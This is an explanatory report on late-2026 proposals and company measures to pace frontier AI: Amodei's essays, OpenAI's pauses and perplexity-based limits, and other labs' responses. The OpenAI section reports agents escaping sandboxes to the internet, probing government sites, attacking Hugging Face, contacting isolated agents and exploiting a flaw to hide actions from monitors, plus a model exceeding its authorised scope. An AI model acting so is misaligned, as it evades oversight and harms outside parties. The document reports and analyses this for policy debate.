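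Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would then carry out mandatory tests. The tests would cover biology, hacking, loss of control and other threats to national security, along with the developer's protections against model theft. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could use a defined administrative process to block a release, a training run or internal use. Anthropic had asked for such a process in June, when it objected to the unexplained order against Fable 5.

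Every frontier developer would also have to accept embedded evaluators. They could work for the government or for licensed private organisations, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile opinion piece.

The most specific proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei accepts that developers will use AI in their research, but he wants to prevent full self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Work on safety, security and alignment would probably be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear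 reactor.

If a developer finished training such a model on 1 March, its researchers could start using it for this purpose on 30 April with a 60-day wait, or on 30 May with a 90-day wait. The summaries of the proposal mention no ban on selling the model in the meantime.

The researchers would still have the previous model, so they would keep working at their old speed. The time they lost would depend on how much the new model sped up research. If it doubled the speed, a 90-day wait would set them back by about 45 days, because they would spend 90 days on work that could have taken 45. If it made research only 10% faster, they would lose about eight days. A fixed waiting period therefore delays research more as models become better at AI research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down.

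Amodei's fifth principle, pacing, would give an agency a broader power. The agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each one. It could block the training or deployment of any model that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if the model posed no imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require officials to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" first. Amodei named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal body that tests AI models, as a candidate for the job. He proposed no figures for the thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

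Amodei was also open to limiting the computing power that developers use for research, but Johnson reports that he preferred blocking because it gives developers a reason to build safer technology. Blocking would let a developer with excellent safeguards go ahead while stopping a careless one, whereas a limit on computing power would hold back both equally. But blocking depends on good tests of ability and safety, and current tests are imperfect. Officials could measure computing power more easily.

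Amodei wanted a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules. He said obeying the federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly caused. He also supported tighter controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

Anthropic had recently been asking Congress for something much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been promoting a draft bill, and the full text became public three days later. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have sought to stop a model, and it would have had to get a federal judge's order and show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.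 Critics said this would affect parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

An Anthropic policy official said within days that the company would revise the part on state laws, and Part 2 is consistent with that. The rest of the difference is harder to explain. The company may have changed its mind in six weeks, or it may prefer the public proposal but have offered Congress one it thought could pass. Amodei did not name a bill or sponsor for the speed limit, so the leaked draft is still the more detailed evidence of what Anthropic has asked legislators to enact.

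### Three different delays

Amodei described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily. Diario TI notes that he presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. They include a postponed training run, a waiting period and a hold on releases. Several news reports confused these with one another.

The six-week delay applies to pretraining. Anthropic moved the planned start of its next model's training from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. If the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, it would wait longer.

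Anthropic used the delay partly to move technical staff from building and running models to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved, with no return date, and more than 100 others were to follow, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It was replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Moving staff may slow the company for longer than the postponement does, because anyone still working on security in February won't be building the next model.

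Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. By the same calculation as before, waiting to use a model that doubled the speed of research would set the company back about a week.

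Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, and he said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The exemption could be hard to apply. During the two weeks, an engineer could use the new model to build a better system for monitoring AI agents, but not to make the training software faster. If the engineer used it to fix a security flaw in the training software and the fix also made training faster, someone would have to decide which kind of work it was. Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge such cases.

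The hold on releases has no fixed length. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that check requests and answers for signs of harmful use. The existing ones were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In Amodei's account, the hold on releases ends when the classifiers are good enough, although Johnson writes as if the six weeks applied to a model's public release.

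He did not name the affected models or give their original launch dates. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Either the hold began after those releases, or the company did not count these updates as new frontier models.

### What the delays cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" partly because, he argued, American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and closer still to one another. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over a rival, and between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead he describes over China.

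In September he hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, so a six-week delay looks small. He wanted all the leading developers to slow down together, though, and could reply that one company was never supposed to provide that time alone. A delay by Anthropic does not postpone dangerous abilities at other companies.

Anthropic had probably made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei said the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's staff were already using the model, so the company lost sales but could still apply Mythos to its own research. The US government's order in June then kept the public version off the market for another 18 days.

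More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-week delay is nearly a quarter of that six-month period. But postponing a training run loses no sales until the finished model would have gone on sale, so any lost sales could not have shown up in Anthropic's revenue by November.

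In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had "recently" decided to delay the pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights, or trained parameters, from theft. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The delay in the prospectus is very likely the same one, since the length, the stage and the main reason all match.

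The prospectus is good evidence that the delay was real, because a company can be held liable for a false statement in one. Even Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that something was postponed. The prospectus also shows that Amodei's announcement on 30 November was not entirely new. Anthropic had first described the delay to investors as a business risk and then, after the listing, to the public as an example of responsible conduct, though both descriptions can be true.

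Other parts of the filing fit less well with the essays. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as telling investors that, apart from embedded evaluators, pacing would have to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic's main business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to want limits on the whole industry's pace, but little reason to observe a long limit alone. That may explain why Anthropic proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry and adopted 14 for itself.

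Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company had begun trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. The rise is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, because investors could have read about the delay five weeks earlier, and a large index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. There were also rumours that Anthropic had found a new way to break encryption.

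Shareholders would find it hard to make Anthropic cut a delay short. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses a majority of the board, and the directors must weigh the company's public purpose against investors' returns. The decision to shorten a delay would therefore rest largely with the founders and directors.

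### Objections, and Amodei's replies

Many of Anthropic's critics doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start in January, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The 14 days are equally hard to verify, since Amodei did not say that anyone would check or publish a record of how staff used a new model. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

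Other readers replied that the company was also moving many researchers to safety work, which would be a disruptive way to disguise a normal break. One thought an employee would expose the company if the pause were fake. The embedded evaluators could do more to establish whether it was real if they had access to the training schedule and were free to publish what they found. Amodei wrote that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". He was arguing for a law, but the remark also supports the critics' doubts about Anthropic's voluntary measures.

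The timing has made some people suspicious. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, noted that in June the company had filed a draft for the listing shortly before releasing Fable 5 and another policy essay by Amodei. Tech Trenches admits it cannot prove that anyone planned this. A company that releases models so often will publish almost any essay within a few weeks of a launch. The releases also broke no promise, because Amodei had said in September that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But they show that the essay did not keep finished models off the market for long.

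Critics also complain that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. A company that has just raised $81 billion can more easily afford testing, evaluators and waiting periods than a small one approaching the frontier. Hot Air adds that the outside evaluators come from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic's founders. It also quotes a critic who says legislation Anthropic circulated would have covered models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher.

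Amodei replied that the regulation he supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". If the critic described the draft correctly, its threshold did not fit that aim well, because it would have covered models far behind the frontier. The EU uses the same threshold for its presumption of systemic risk. Lawmakers could address the objection about evaluators by using government staff, which Amodei's outline allows.

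Hot Air also argues that an American law would slow only American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Amodei answers that the United States can slow China by other means, especially export controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He puts China 6 to 12 months behind. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The two estimates cover different groups of models, but if China's gap is closer to four months, the United States would have room for fewer six-week delays than Amodei suggests.

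People who are more worried about AI say Anthropic's CEO asks for too little. On the day of the listing, more than a hundred protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, Nolan reports. Greg Casar responded to the new essay by promoting the bill he and Bernie Sanders had written to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

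thezvi supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would have much force as written. A developer that wanted to could write a risk report that met the legal requirement and revealed little. He says Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and another that it actually works by. Testing would have the same weakness unless a bad result had definite consequences. Amodei's proposed blocking power would supply those consequences, but only once an agency had set thresholds that he has left open.

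In reply to calls for a ban, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits were great, and that it was possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained what would change his mind, and wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer, including those in China, took part.

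## OpenAI's answer: pauses, a shelved model and shared capability limits

Amodei said that no incident had led Anthropic to postpone its training run. OpenAI, by contrast, paused, held back or shelved work on its most capable models five times between early August and late September 2026, because the models had escaped from test environments or done badly in internal tests. No government is reported to have asked for any of these stops. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June is the only OpenAI delay that year known to have followed an official request.

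OpenAI had itself raised pacing with officials. In July, Altman said he had spoken to the White House about the "need" to pace AI development, according to Ghaffary and Metz's *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*.

### Five stoppages in two months

The August dates below come from OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, and from Axios and Reuters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* report the end of the September pause.

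| What OpenAI stopped | Why | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal work on GPT-6 Astra without stronger controls | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Announced 7 August | None reported; release began 3 September |
| Reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment | Safety concerns after the Hugging Face attack | Announced 18 August | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Same | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
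| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | 20 September | 1 October |
| October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Reported 28 September | None reported |

The August stops were partial. Staff could keep working on Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, if their work met the stronger controls. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted the large run. The stops probably delayed that release by weeks at most.

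The September pause was much broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access from a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause also restricted what OpenAI's own staff could do with these models.

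The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Those incidents gave officials reason to complain, but the reports describe the pause as OpenAI's own decision.

During the eleven-day pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. According to OpenAI, as quoted by ANI, the agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

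OpenAI fixed what it found and restarted reinforcement-learning training and internal inference on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. The day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. It had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

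OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that had agreed to pause for only as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know about the restart sooner.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI changing a release date. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions its user had permitted. For example, an agent with this problem might be asked to repair one server and change settings on another that nobody had mentioned.

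OpenAI kept building better models after dropping this release. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a chart the company published in November included GPT-6.2 and an even stronger internal model.

### When OpenAI's own rules require a stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the conditions under which the company may develop and release dangerous models. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

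OpenAI may release a High model only once safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk are in place. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. This partly explains the first August stop, which came when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical in hacking.

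OpenAI can release a model that it has rated Critical. It gave Astra that rating on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Only a small group of testers got access to the model's full hacking abilities, Axios reported. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence on each model, but the company's leadership makes the decision.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed. It must also say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

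If a competitor sold a model with Astra's hacking skills and no filters, OpenAI could loosen some of its own filters, arguing that they protected few people because criminals would use the other model. That argument may sometimes be correct, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it was, and outsiders could easily check only whether the company had announced the change. Anthropic's rewritten policy has a similar weakness, since a rival's progress can release the company from a pause.

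Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so these conditions may change.

### Evaluators and national rules

OpenAI was discussing a wider slowdown before Amodei published his September essay. In a company-wide meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI might pace its development, perhaps with several other labs, though some might not agree. Ghaffary and Metz also quote a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

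OpenAI was under pressure from within its own field. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit his job and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had employed him, of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 150 million views. The next day OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

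After Amodei's essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. According to thezvi, OpenAI has only partly kept this promise, since its evaluators, like Anthropic's, have less access than employees do. The review by METR and Redwood shows that outsiders can find serious faults when OpenAI gives them access, but a single visit is not enough, because the patches were left unverified.

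### Pachocki's common yardstick

An agreement to stop at a certain level of ability needs a way to measure it. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree on limits based partly on it.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a test text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then:

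log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. These multiply to 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.16, and the log-perplexity is about 1.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave the last token 40% instead of 10% would have a perplexity of 2.24 and a log-perplexity of 0.80.

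OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities on its internal codebase. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A more recent model, which scored about 0.76, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and the recent model gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%.

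He does not know what those capabilities will be. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training mostly draws them out, and that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He had watched a model solve one open mathematical problem after another, and thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. He doubts work on monitoring and alignment would keep up.

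He therefore wants the industry to set a first limit and name a concrete research result that developers must achieve before passing it. His example of such a result is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the limit were 0.70, a developer whose new model had reached 0.72 could keep training it until it reached 0.70, then would have to stop until somebody had built the new kind of monitor.

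PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki proposed no number for the first limit and no date for adopting it. There may not be much time to set the limit, because the gap between 0.76 and 0.70 is smaller than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for capability limits. Developers have used it since the early GPT models, whereas they outgrow most benchmarks within a few years. A perplexity limit would apply whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model, so it would still work if a company automated its laboratory. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, so a limit could take effect before anyone in the company used the finished model.

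Perplexity also accounts for gains in training efficiency, which a limit on computing power misses. If a developer learns to train the same model with half the computation, it moves further below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, even though the model is just as capable and its perplexity is unchanged. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute", but is unsure that it is the right measure for pacing.

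OpenAI also gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, which show competitors more clearly how far it has got. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI progress, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!"

### How a perplexity limit could fail

Scores from two companies are hard to compare. Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexity is useful for comparing models on the same test data, split into tokens in the same way. Suppose another developer's software splits the four-token text above into eight tokens, and its model gives the text the same probability, 0.01. Its log-perplexity would be 0.58 instead of 1.15, though both models predicted the text equally well. thezvi reports a concern that a change in how text was split into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted OpenAI's chart.

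Developers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Choosing the text is harder. Other companies do not have OpenAI's codebase, and if OpenAI gave it to them, they might train their models on it, which would inflate the scores. Pachocki concedes that different test data make comparison difficult, and hopes that greater openness will produce a solution. An outside evaluator could keep a secret set of texts and test every company's models on it, but would need access to the models before release.

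Perplexity also doesn't measure abilities that a model gains after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, greatly increases ability without lowering the score. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's score, GPT-5.2 could have passed as a minor advance. thezvi says perplexity therefore misses "at least half the picture". Pachocki did propose using it with other measurements, and pretraining has again produced large gains since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now than it was in 2024 or 2025.

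A limit would also give developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is, because a company that wanted to keep going would benefit from a bad score. Until now, researchers have had no such reason and have tried to lower perplexity. The company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put more effort into later training. It could also leave the kind of text the test uses out of the training data, or alter the model's reported probabilities to make it seem less certain. In the four-token example, reporting 10% for the last token when the model gave it 40% would raise the log-perplexity from 0.80 to 1.15. An evaluator who ran the original model could catch the false report, but could not easily object to an early end to pretraining.

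Equal steps in the score may not mean equal steps in ability either. Text is never fully predictable, so log-perplexity has an unknown minimum above zero. As models approach it, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger jumps in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would then allow bigger and bigger jumps.

Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. They are right, but Pachocki proposed a measure of general ability, and an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

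### The memo of 30 November

Altman called Pachocki's essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Eight days later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay and Burnham's hearing in Parliament.

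The memo's two principles are that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

Safety policies generally focus on whether a model does what people intend, but under the first principle, Altman and Brockman would limit even a model that does. "Even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI," they write, a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control (Mint's *People must remain in control of future*). For instance, a government might follow such a system's economic advice for years without anyone being able to tell whether it was good.

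The second principle is closer to usable. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what models do, and that OpenAI considers perplexity and other evaluations the most promising basis for the thresholds. OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its scores.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the memo does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the memo "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

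That fairly describes what the memo requires today. OpenAI could comply fully and still release its next model on schedule, because no threshold exists yet. The memo also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is less ambitious, but a legislator could write it into a bill without first solving the measurement problem.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment. They want shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which the company has not quantified. The pause lasted eleven days, about a quarter as long as Anthropic's postponement, but it stopped work that was already under way.

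## Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and European developers: endorsements and refusals

In his September essay, Amodei asked every frontier developer to host evaluators and agree on limits. The heads of the other large American developers answered within three days. Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported slower progress, and Mark Zuckerberg did not. They were all responding to a competitor, and no government is reported to have asked any of them to slow down. Von der Leyen's invitation came on 16 September, after their replies. Several European companies rejected Amodei's proposal the same week.

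### Google: support for pacing, and four new models

On 13 September, Hassabis wrote on X that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said this was why he had recently proposed a standards body for frontier AI.

Under that July proposal, developers would share each new model with an American standards body 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the labs could coordinate a slowdown (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*). The proposal was based on FINRA, which supervises American brokers (thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that Hassabis had no plan for handling a model that proved dangerous. A coordinated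 slowdown is a partial answer, but Hassabis raised it only as a possibility.

The 30-day rule would not in itself make releases less frequent. A developer could have several models under review at once and still launch one every two weeks, each a month later than without the rule.

Google was planning to release models more often. In July it announced that new models and updates would arrive almost monthly, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. It was already training Gemini 4, which it called its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" (9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026)). An earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its June launch. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* concludes that Google chose to concentrate on Gemini 4 instead, so the missed launch was not an early case of pacing.

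On 30 September, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, as "rolling out soon" (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Members of Google's Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners early access to the company's strongest cybersecurity tools, got it first. On 13 October, he announced that Argon was available to everyone.

Google introduced a stronger model, Carbon, 15 days later. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a post that Carbon "shows the pace at which we're pushing the frontier" (The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*). Kavukcuoglu said that "our researchers and models are working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster", while also strengthening safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*). Amodei had cited that kind of AI-assisted research as a reason to slow down.

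Google was more careful about who could use Carbon. At first it gave access only to selected cyber defenders, with other trusted partners to follow and a general release after that (Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026)). It had good reason to be careful, because with its guardrails off, Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into an attack. GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI rates as critical, scored 42.4%.

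Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing, according to Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026). Google gave no date for Carbon's wider release, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests delayed it.

The next model, Gemini 4 Neon, reached customers faster. Google released it to developers and paying subscribers on the day it was announced, according to *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Neon scored 61 on a general index of ability, slightly above Carbon. Google reserved a special cybersecurity version for trusted defenders. Neon replaced Argon and was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. That schedule was faster than the one Google had announced in July, before Hassabis endorsed pacing.

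In Google's defence, Gemini 4 was in training well before Amodei's essay, and Amodei wanted the developers to slow down together. The releases show that Google did not slow down unilaterally, but not that it would reject a limit that also applied to its rivals.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets written conditions for releasing a model. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, if a model has reached one of these levels, Google must review the case for its safety before launching it externally. For levels that concern AI research, Google must also do this review before large-scale internal use.

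Google assessed Argon against the framework in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of the thresholds. Google released Argon anyway. Reaching a threshold therefore doesn't stop a release if Google judges its safeguards good enough, much as OpenAI could release Astra after rating it critical.

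### xAI: an endorsement, then Grok 4.7

Musk replied to Amodei's essay by posting "Dario is right", according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls*. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but there is no report of Musk making the same promise or naming a model that xAI would delay.

xAI released Grok 4.7 nine days after the essay. The model must have been nearly finished by then, so the launch says little about how Musk would treat a future one. He could have postponed it, however, and is not reported to have considered doing so.

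If governments restricted only the models with the highest overall scores, they could also miss a model like Grok 4.7. It scored only 34 on the index on which Carbon scored 59, yet Engadget reports that it tied with Argon and Astra for first place in a test of repairing software flaws. A developer needs to understand a flaw to repair it, and the same understanding can help an attacker.

xAI's written commitments do not set a pace either. It signed the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which leave each company to set its own risk limits. Musk also signed the White House accord on 29 September.

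### Meta: each company should set its own pace

Some early reports, including PYMNTS's *Microsoft Latest Tech Giant Calling for Slower AI Development*, counted Meta among the companies calling for a slowdown. Zuckerberg disagreed on 15 September, writing that every lab had the "responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace its own safety required, and could do so on its own (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) described this as a break with the calls for a joint slowdown.

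Zuckerberg's example of self-regulation was Meta's Muse, which the company delayed "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking other labs to delay their models at the same time. He said the delay was "clearly the right thing for people and for us" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

If the account is accurate, Meta held a model back for longer than Anthropic postponed its training run. But Meta delayed a release, so its staff may have kept using the model. Zuckerberg did not say which version of Muse he meant or when it had been due. The delay came before Amodei's essay, so it was not a response to the call for pacing.

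Meta would probably lose less than the leading developers by delaying releases on its own. In late October, Hindustan Times listed Meta's Muse Wonder among recent releases, with a score of 50 on the index that Carbon led with 59. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI would all lose sales by waiting, but Anthropic or OpenAI might also lose the lead.

Zuckerberg argued that customers would reject agents that ignored their instructions, and that companies would be liable for harm. The first argument is reasonable for customers, but it works less well for outsiders such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a different product, so only the threat of liability would have given OpenAI a reason to protect it.

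*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places Zuckerberg close to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Huang considers safety an engineering problem that needs few new laws, though he thinks companies should not release products they are unsure about. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would need fewer of them if they slowed down.

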